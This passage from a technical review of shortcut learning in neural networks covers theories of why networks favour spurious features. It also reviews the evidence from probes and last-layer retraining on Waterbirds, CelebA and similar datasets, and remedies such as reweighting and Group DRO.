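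Tuning the learning rate and weight decay alone changed the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training on CelebA by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues suggest that the better settings also kept margins from growing too far apart. In the best run, the loss was similar in the majority and minority groups, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The two theories also explain the output penalty differently. Puli and colleagues found that their linear data violate an assumption behind the starvation theorem, but the penalty still works on them. Unlike the theorem, equal margins can explain that result.

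*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* gives a reason to doubt that large margins are the whole explanation. It analyses a linear network trained with squared loss, which rewards a margin of exactly 1 and penalises anything larger. The training examples form clusters, such as waterbirds on water or waterbirds on land. If the clusters lie in perpendicular directions at a distance of 1 from the origin, the size of the network's weight on a cluster's direction is

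π / (σ<sup>2</sup> + π)

where π is the cluster's share of the examples and σ<sup>2</sup> is the average variance within clusters. Without any variance, large and small clusters get the same weight. With a variance of 1, a cluster containing 47.5% of the examples gets a weight of 0.32 and one containing 2.5% gets 0.02. The network then relies mostly on the directions of the majority clusters, although nothing in the loss favours large margins.

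The paper also proves that a linear network trained with the output penalty approaches this solution as the penalty becomes very strong. Puli's theorem about equal margins reaches a different result because it assumes that the core feature has exactly the same size in every example, which allows a classifier to make all the margins equal. When examples vary within each cluster, a linear network generally can't equalise the margins, and the best compromise favours the larger clusters. Real pictures of birds vary a great deal, so controlling margins should reduce reliance on the background but may not eliminate it.

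### Which feature a network learns first

A network's early preference can affect what it learns later, so several analyses focus on which feature it learns first. In the simplest case, a very wide network trained with squared loss, the error in each direction shrinks as e<sup>−ηλ*t*</sup>, where *t* is time, η is the learning rate and λ measures how prominent the direction is in the training data. If λ is 0.95 for one direction and 0.05 for another, 78% of the error in the second remains when only 1% remains in the first. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* shows that directions shared by larger clusters have a larger λ, so the network learns the majority pattern first.

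Hermann and colleagues used the same kind of theory to ask whether a feature's availability matters independently of its predictivity. Their calculation uses a kernel, a function that describes how much training on one input changes the output for another. They gave two features adjustable strengths, *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>, and calculated how sensitive the trained network's outputs were to each strength.

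In a linear network, the two sensitivities are always equal in size. In a network with a ReLU layer, the difference between them has the same sign as

*a*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>μ<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> − *a*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>μ<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>

where μ increases with a feature's predictivity. If the features are equally predictive, the network is therefore more sensitive to the more available one. Availability can also compensate for lower predictivity. A shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 has a μ of 1.04, compared with 1.28 for a core feature with a predictivity of 0.90. The network is more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut is about 1.24 times as strong.

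This result matches the direction of the bias in Hermann's experiments but gives little information about its size. The difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative, so a small change in strength has an extremely small effect. The calculation also replaces the exact ReLU kernel with an approximation and assumes that examples of the same class vary very little.

The linear result seems to contradict Puli's experiment, in which a linear classifier favoured an amplified shortcut. One likely reason is that Hermann's data contained only the two features, so the model had no separate noise it could use to memorise exceptions. A linear model can therefore lack this availability bias in one setting and still rely on a shortcut in another.

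### A shortcut that hides a combination

Kernel calculations treat a network as almost linear in its parameters, which leaves out how real networks develop new features during training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) avoided this simplification in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each example is a list of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label alone, so the network has to learn the combination. The third number is a shortcut that matches the label with probability *p*, and the rest are noise.

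They analysed a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, trained in the standard way on new examples at every step. Training goes through three phases. The table gives their approximate lengths as multiples of 1/η, leaving out constant factors, with θ as the size of the initial weights:

| Phase | Length | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | √(ln *d* / *d*) | Each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the sign that helps predict the label |
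| Ib | ln ln *d* | The shortcut's weights grow exponentially until the network's answers follow it almost entirely |
| II | ln *d* / ln ln *d* + ln(1/θ) | The shortcut's growth slows, and large majority margins suppress the XOR feature |

In phase Ib, the weights for the XOR feature also grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a much larger head start. The shortcut affects the output directly, while the XOR feature becomes useful only after a neuron starts to combine the right two numbers. In phase II, as in the Waterbirds calculation, the majority examples already have large margins and therefore produce little learning signal.

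LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that the network then gets almost every majority example right and almost every minority example wrong. This holds for as many training steps as a network would need to learn XOR without a shortcut. The theorem requires the share of exceptions, 1 − *p*, to shrink faster than 1/ln *d* as the lists get longer. Because this condition only describes a rate, it gives no cut-off for a particular dataset.

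If the share of exceptions stays fixed, the outcome can be different. The shortcut's growth stops when the typical margin reaches ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is the shortcut's best weight in the Waterbirds calculation. In an idealised version with a single neuron, the weight on the XOR feature then grows at a rate of

2*p*(1 − *p*) · ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

The factor 2*p*(1 − *p*) is the remaining learning signal from the same calculation. The rate is 0.28 when *p* is 0.95 and 0.014 when *p* is 0.999. If the XOR feature starts with a weight of 0.01, it needs about 22 times as long to catch up when *p* is 0.999.

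Simulations of larger networks with *d* = 100 support this. With enough exceptions, some neurons began to learn the XOR feature after about 500 steps while others kept using the shortcut, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. The researchers have not proved this result for a whole network, so the claim that the core feature catches up has weaker support than the theorem about very rare exceptions.

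### The cost of a complicated rule

The description-length account of Marty and colleagues assumes that a network learns the rule that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe both the rule and its errors on each example. It does not model the steps of training.

Consider a shortcut that is right 95% of the time and a rule that is always right. The shortcut's errors cost

−0.95·log<sub>2</sub> 0.95 − 0.05·log<sub>2</sub> 0.05 = 0.286 bits

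per example, while the exact rule has no errors to correct. If the exact rule takes 900 more bits to describe, it becomes cheaper after 900 / 0.286, or about 3,140 examples. With a shortcut that is right 99.9% of the time, the errors cost only 0.0114 bits per example, and the switch comes at about 79,000 examples.

Fewer exceptions are needed to justify the exact rule when exceptions are rarer. At a rate of 5%, it takes about 157 exceptions among 3,140 examples, but at 0.1% it takes only 79 among 79,000. This is because correcting each exception takes more bits when the shortcut is nearly always right. A very large dataset may therefore contain enough exceptions even if they make up a small share of it.

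To test the theory, Marty and colleagues measured the fixed cost of each rule. They trained networks on increasingly large sets of examples in which only one feature was informative, and added up the extra loss before the network had learned it. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. The fixed cost is therefore close to availability, and can differ between networks. But the researchers measured each feature alone and then predicted which one networks would rely on when the features appeared together, so the theory is more than a restatement of the result.

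The same reasoning explains why more data made networks in Marty's digit task switch from shape to a watermark. In that version of the task, wrong labels limited shape to 85% accuracy. The pictures came equally from two sources that linked colour to the label in opposite ways, so colour alone was useless. But the watermark revealed the source, so a network could combine it with colour to predict the label exactly.

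To use this cue, the network had to learn 50 watermark patterns for each source. Relying on shape adds 0.61 bits of error per example, while the combination of watermark and colour adds none. If the combination took 10,000 more bits to describe than shape, it would give the shorter total description after about 16,400 examples. Larger sets of patterns delayed the switch from shape to the combination. After switching, the networks would fail on pictures from a new source, even though they had made better use of the training data.

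The theory therefore predicts a range of dataset sizes in which a network relies on the core feature. With fewer examples, it uses a simple shortcut. With more, it may use a complicated shortcut, but only if that shortcut predicts the training labels better than the core feature does.

The theory's main limitation is that it assumes training finds the shortest description. The evidence for this assumption is experimental, and Marty and colleagues tested it only on small networks and small images because each measurement required many rounds of training. Their theory also treats rules as using separate features, so it predicts sudden switches, whereas they observed gradual ones.

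### Where the predictions agree and differ

In all these accounts, examples where the shortcut fails are important. They preserve some learning signal for the core feature, force a max-margin classifier to memorise noise, and lengthen any description of the data that uses the shortcut. The accounts therefore all predict that adding such examples will make a network rely less on the shortcut. This fits CoinRun, where a few randomly placed coins made a large difference.

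The accounts disagree about what happens if the share of exceptions stays the same:

| | Waterbirds calculation | Large margins | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training on the same examples | The core feature slowly catches up | The shortcut stays dominant | No prediction |
| More examples | No change for a given number of steps | The core feature wins once there are too many exceptions to memorise | The core feature wins, but a complicated cue may replace it later |

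In the calculation with 10,000 noise numbers, memorising exceptions is easier than using the core feature until there are about 2,500 exceptions. The XOR analysis doesn't distinguish between the two rows of the table, because every training step uses new examples.

Different results support different accounts. The Waterbirds network did far better in its worst group after full training than after one pass through the data, as expected if the core feature catches up slowly. Shah's networks never switched to the better features and apparently memorised the exceptions, which fits the large-margin account better. Marty and colleagues observed switches as they added examples, which supports the description-length account, but the large-margin account also predicts that more examples can help.

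Several of these mechanisms may operate in the same network. To separate them, researchers would need to keep the share of exceptions fixed and vary the number of examples independently of the number of training steps. Marty and colleagues varied the number of examples but trained each network until it stopped improving, so networks with more data could also train for more steps.

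## Whether the missed feature is absent from the model or present and unused

Researchers have tested whether a network that relies on the background has also learned what distinguishes the birds. They have looked for information about the bird in the network's activations, or retrained part of the network to see whether the rest already contains the features needed to tell the birds apart.

### What a probe can show

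To train a probe, researchers run pictures through a trained network, record the activations *h* at one layer, and fit

*p*(waterbird) = σ(*w*·*h* + *c*)

where σ turns a score into a probability, and *w* and *c* are the probe's own parameters. The network itself doesn't change. If the probe classifies new pictures better than guessing, the activations contain information about the bird.

The network may still not use that information. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, *b* for the bird and *g* for the background, and the final score is 2*g*. A probe can read *b* perfectly, but changing *b* would never change the score. Activations also contain information that training did not put there, as Hermann and Lampinen found when they probed untrained networks. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent either, because it may be in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

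### A new last layer

The last layer of an image classifier is a weighted sum of activations, so a probe can replace it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the usual way, then replaced only its last layer. They fitted the new layer on held-out pictures, with equal numbers from all four groups so that the background no longer predicted the bird. The two smallest groups had only 133 held-out pictures each, which limited a balanced set to 532. The researchers fitted a layer on each of ten such sets and averaged the weights.

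Accuracy in the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The new last layer learned from only a few hundred pictures, each represented by about 2,000 activations. It could hardly have learned to recognise birds unless the activations already separated them well, so much of the failure came from the original last layer's weights.

Removing the background pointed the same way. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of matching backgrounds, then tested them on ordinary pictures and on birds against plain grey:

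| Backgrounds that match the bird in training | Worst group, ordinary pictures | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even with no exceptions to learn from, the network recognised birds on grey almost as well as one trained on balanced data.

The researchers also reversed the task, making the background the label and the bird the shortcut. When the training set has no exceptions, the two tasks have identical labels. Worst-group accuracy was 38.4% when the answer had to match the bird and 36.1% when it had to match the background. A network that always followed one of the two would have scored very well on one measure and close to zero on the other, so these networks relied on both. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's scores for a full picture were close to the sum of its scores for the bird and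 the background alone. The crude rule *s* = *u*·*b* + *v*·*g* therefore describes these networks better than one might expect.

A new last layer did much less to reduce reliance on texture. When researchers refitted the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on the repainted photographs from the texture experiments, its shape share on the cue-conflict pictures rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. A network trained entirely on those photographs reached about 81%. Most of the gain from full training must therefore come from layers below the last one.

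### What pretraining contributes

The networks in the Waterbirds experiments had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. In a follow-up, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new last layer to an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds. It got 88.2% of its worst group right, compared with 92.9% for a network that had also trained on Waterbirds. For ConvNext Large, a bigger network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. The larger ImageNet includes many of the Waterbirds species as categories, so training on Waterbirds added little.

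The claim that the bird is present but underused depends heavily on pretraining on ImageNet. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on Waterbirds without pretraining. It classified 67.4% of the minority-group pictures correctly, and a new last layer raised this only to 73.3%. (This figure combines both minority groups, so accuracy in the worst group can't be higher.) A method that retrained the whole network with full knowledge of the groups reached 76.7%. The network's earlier layers had apparently not learned to recognise the birds well from 4,795 pictures.

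On CelebA, where the label is hair colour, Izmailov and colleagues found a much smaller gap between pretrained and randomly initialised networks. Hair colour is probably easier to learn from scratch than the difference between a gull and a thrush, and CelebA is also far larger.

X-rays look very different from ImageNet photographs, so they help test whether the result extends to medicine. Izmailov and colleagues calculated one AUC for pneumothorax pictures with chest drains and another for those without, and used the lower of the two. Refitting the last layer raised it only from 0.688 to 0.716. The network may have encoded the signs of a collapsed lung poorly, but this test is weaker than the one with birds because the collection has no known pictures of healthy patients with drains. The researchers therefore couldn't build a balanced set for refitting the layer, and the drain still predicted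 the disease in the data they used.

### Where the network stores the shortcut

If the bird and the background had separate neurons, a network could drop the shortcut by switching some neurons off. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, looked for such neurons. For each neuron *i* in the layer before the output, they used a heatmap to find the region of the picture that drove it, then measured how much of that region lay on the shortcut:

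*s*<sub>i</sub> = average of (area of the region on the shortcut / area of the region)

One of their datasets consists of photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the training photographs have a coloured calibration patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones do. A ResNet-18 recognised 57% of malignant lesions when the photographs had no patch and 37% when the researchers inserted one.

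Some neurons responded almost entirely to the patch, but switching off those with a score above 0.7 raised worst-group accuracy only from 37% to 40%. Many others responded to the patch in some pictures and the lesion in others. Refitting the last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy to 71%, and the new layer gave zero weight to 80% of its connections. But the neurons it kept had an average score of 0.39, almost the same as the original 0.40, so it hadn't selectively removed the shortcut neurons.

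Keeping shortcut neurons may help a layer cancel the shortcut. If one neuron outputs *b* + *g* and a shortcut neuron outputs *g*, subtracting the second from the first leaves *b*. Le and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they found that a method that removed connections throughout the network reached 73% while lowering the average score to 0.18. Two networks can therefore do about equally well in the worst group even when one has lost most of its shortcut neurons and the other has kept them.

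When the researchers cut the connections that seemed to encode the patch, accuracy became nearly equal with and without a patch, but accuracy on malignant lesions without one fell from 57% to 49%. Some of those connections had evidently helped the network recognise cancer. In vision transformers, Le and colleagues couldn't find a clear set of shortcut neurons, though refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 66% to 86%. The neuron scores depend on where a heatmap lights up, so they are only a rough guide to what a neuron encodes.

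Chew and Wang measured the same mixing by intervention. They used pictures with a handwritten digit as the shortcut and a photograph as the core feature. They replaced one half at a time with the same half of another picture, and recorded how far the network's output moved:

core share = *E*<sub>core</sub> / (*E*<sub>core</sub> + *E*<sub>shortcut</sub>)

The core share was 69.9% for a standard network, 81.6% after the researchers refitted its last layer, and 95.6% for a network trained on data without the shortcut. Earlier in the network, individual locations usually responded to only one half of the picture, but the network then averaged over all locations, which mixed the responses to the two halves. Chew and Wang replaced the average with a trained weighting of locations, which raised the core share to 95.2%. On Waterbirds, however, the same change raised minority-group accuracy by only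 about one point over a new last layer, so mixing doesn't seem to be the main obstacle there.

### Strong and weak signals in the activations

A feature can also be clearly present but faint. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show why an ordinary probe then tends to pass over it. Researchers usually fit a probe with a penalty on large weights. After some algebra, the penalty is proportional to

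Σ<sub>k</sub> *v*<sub>k</sub><sup>2</sup> / λ<sub>k</sub>

Here λ<sub>k</sub> is the variance of the activations in direction *k*, and *v*<sub>k</sub> is the influence the probe gives that direction once differences in scale are removed. If the variance is 100 in the background's direction and 1 in the bird's, the penalty for the same influence is 100 times smaller through the background.

Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance and none are correlated. This preserves the information in the activations but removes any advantage the background had from its larger variance. On a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, whitening raised the probe's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points, even though the background still predicted the label in the data used to fit the probe. This is good evidence that the background's advantage comes partly from the strength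 of its signal, much as in the experiments where researchers amplified one of two features in the input.

Whitening needs no record of the shortcut, but it relies on the shortcut being the stronger signal. It also helped on CelebA, but Holstege and colleagues found no significant gain on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which negation words are the shortcut. The probe did shift towards weaker signals there, but these were apparently no less tied to the shortcut. Whitening can also inflate directions that are mostly noise, so the researchers used an adjusted estimate of the variances. When probes are used for diagnosis, a low score may understate what the activations contain.

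### Between the image encoder and the answer

Vision-language models are a good place to look for unused information because their image encoder is a separate network. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with their encoders on visual tasks such as judging depth and matching points between two pictures. The researchers read the encoder's answer directly from its activations, without using language. The complete models did much worse than their encoders and often performed close to chance.

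Fu and colleagues examined whether the loss came from passing visual information into the language model or from the wording of the question, and they traced the main weakness to the language model itself. Useful visual information remained accessible throughout the system, but the language model used it poorly and tended to give answers that were common in text.

This supports one explanation of the five-legged puma, in which information about the extra leg reaches the language model but the usual number of legs outweighs it. But depth and matching are different tasks from counting, so results on them don't show that the encoder registered the fifth leg. The closest evidence from text-only models is the SaliTrap follow-up, in which models usually rejected an impossible claim when asked about it separately.

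### Networks that seemed to ignore a feature completely

These results appear to conflict with Shah's experiments, in which networks used only a simple feature and shuffling the complex ones changed nothing. This is partly because the methods measure different things, since shuffling tests whether a network uses a feature and a probe tests whether the network encodes it. A network can encode a feature without using it, so both results can be true of the same network.

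Kirichenko and colleagues checked this on pictures like Shah's, with a 0 or a 1 in the top half. The bottom half, which was the core feature, showed a digit (7 or 9), clothing (coat or dress) or a vehicle (car or truck). The networks had no pretraining. When the halves always agreed in training, worst-group accuracy was 0% on pictures where they could conflict. With a new last layer, the same networks identified the lower digit or the clothing with high accuracy, but they did not reliably identify the vehicle.

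An additional test makes the first two successes less impressive. The researchers trained a network on the top digits alone, then fitted a new last layer to classify the bottom halves. This layer correctly classified 92.5% of the digits, 92.1% of the clothing and 61.4% of the vehicles. Detectors for strokes and edges evidently work on sevens and coats as well as on zeros and ones. A probe can therefore find a feature that the network did not need for the task it was trained on.

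*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) looked more closely at the vehicles, using a small fully connected network trained for 2,000 passes through the data. Exchanging the cars and trucks had almost no effect on the network's answers, while exchanging the digits made nearly all of them wrong. A probe of the combined middle layers of five such networks identified the vehicle only 65.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Yunis warns that even this figure is probably too high, because the probe was nearly as large as the network. The vehicle feature is therefore better described as mostly absent than as present and unused.

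Yunis then trained more networks while blocking the directions in the weights that earlier ones had relied on most. These networks did use the vehicles, since swapping cars and trucks made more than 60% of their answers wrong. But the probe's accuracy rose only to 69.3%, with a spread of 3.9 points, so the probe barely distinguished networks that relied heavily on a feature from networks that ignored it.

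Three differences between the experiments could explain why some networks encode the core feature and others don't.

Pretraining explains much of the Waterbirds result, since the network had features for birds before it learned the shortcut. But pretraining isn't always necessary, because Kirichenko's networks learned to recognise the vehicles without it when their training data contained exceptions to the shortcut.

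When 1% or 5% of the training pictures had a top half that contradicted the label, a new last layer recovered the bottom half almost as well as a network trained on bottom halves alone. This held for all three kinds of picture, so a few such exceptions can be enough for a network to learn a feature it would otherwise miss. They aren't always enough, since Shah's networks apparently memorised their exceptions and kept using only the simple feature. Nobody probed those networks, so they may have encoded some of the complex features anyway.

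Izmailov and colleagues found that the length of training had little effect on what a new last layer could recover, although it sometimes changed the network's own accuracy a great deal. But their networks were pretrained, and a network that starts from random parameters needs time to form any features. Yunis's long training shows that time alone is not enough when the data contain no exceptions.

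Pretraining and exceptions thus seem to be partial substitutes. A pretrained network can encode the bird without exceptions, and a network that wasn't pretrained can learn to encode a truck if it has exceptions to learn from. The feature is most likely to be missing when it is hard to extract and the network has neither pretraining nor exceptions.

### What the remedies reveal about causes

The simplest remedy for a shortcut is to change how much each group counts. Standard training minimises

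*L* = Σ<sub>g</sub> π<sub>g</sub>*L*<sub>g</sub>

where *L*<sub>g</sub> is the average loss in group *g* and π<sub>g</sub> is the group's share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the pictures. Reweighting gives each of the four groups a quarter of the total, which multiplies the influence of these pictures by about 21. Group DRO, the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested when they introduced Waterbirds, goes further and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst.

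Izmailov and colleagues compared these methods on a pretrained ResNet-50, before and after refitting the last layer. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds:

| | As trained | With a new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 68.9% | 91.1% |
| Reweighting, full training | 67.7% | 91.3% |
| Reweighting, stopped early | 77.4% | 90.7% |
| Group DRO, full training | 68.5% | 88.2% |
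| Group DRO, stopped early | 90.7% | 89.9% |

Reweighting had no effect by the end of training, because a network that has memorised the exceptions has almost no loss on them, and multiplying that loss by 21 makes little difference. Its failure is therefore evidence of memorisation and doesn't show that the imbalance between groups was harmless. Group DRO worked well when the researchers stopped it early, but it had mainly found better weights for the features. The last column shows no sign that the features themselves were better than those from standard training.

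Both methods require knowing the shortcut in advance, because someone has to record the group of every training picture. Training a new last layer requires such records only for a small balanced set. If the new layer succeeds, the information was already in the network and easy to extract. If it fails, the feature may be absent, mixed with the shortcut, or too faint to learn from a few hundred examples.

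Methods presented as working without group labels often use them to choose their settings. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point this out for Just Train Twice, among others, in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*. They also prove a limit on Group DRO when the list of groups is incomplete. Any population contains at least one group for which, if it is omitted, either standard training was already optimal for the remaining groups or some optimal solution does worse on the omitted group than standard training would. The theorem doesn't establish this for every omitted group.

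Their own method freezes the network and adjusts its final scores in the directions where low-confidence errors are concentrated. Without using group labels, even for tuning, it raised worst-group accuracy on a set of intensive-care records from 72.1% to 78.2%. Since the features stayed the same, the network must already have contained information about these patients that its output had not used well. The groups were combinations of race and gender, so the result doesn't show that a shortcut caused the original errors.

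Varied data can repair either fault, because the whole network trains on it. Le and colleagues kept the number of Waterbirds training pictures fixed and changed the share of exceptions. A pretrained ResNet-18 recognised 22% of waterbirds on land when there were no exceptions in training, 46% when exceptions made up 5% of each class, 74% at 25% and 84% at 50%. These gains alone don't show whether the network learned more about birds or only gave them more weight. Kirichenko's test on grey backgrounds favours the second explanation for pretrained networks, since accuracy on the birds alone hardly changed with the share of exceptions. For the cars and trucks, exceptions improved what a new last layer could recover, so in that case they helped the network learn the feature itself.

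Someone has to know the shortcut to add the right exceptions, but broad pretraining doesn't require that knowledge. After standard training on Waterbirds, without background labels, the ConvNext Large network classified 88.9% of its worst group correctly, about 20 percentage points more than the ResNet-50. Part of that gain may come from its size and design, and part from pretraining on images of many of the same species.
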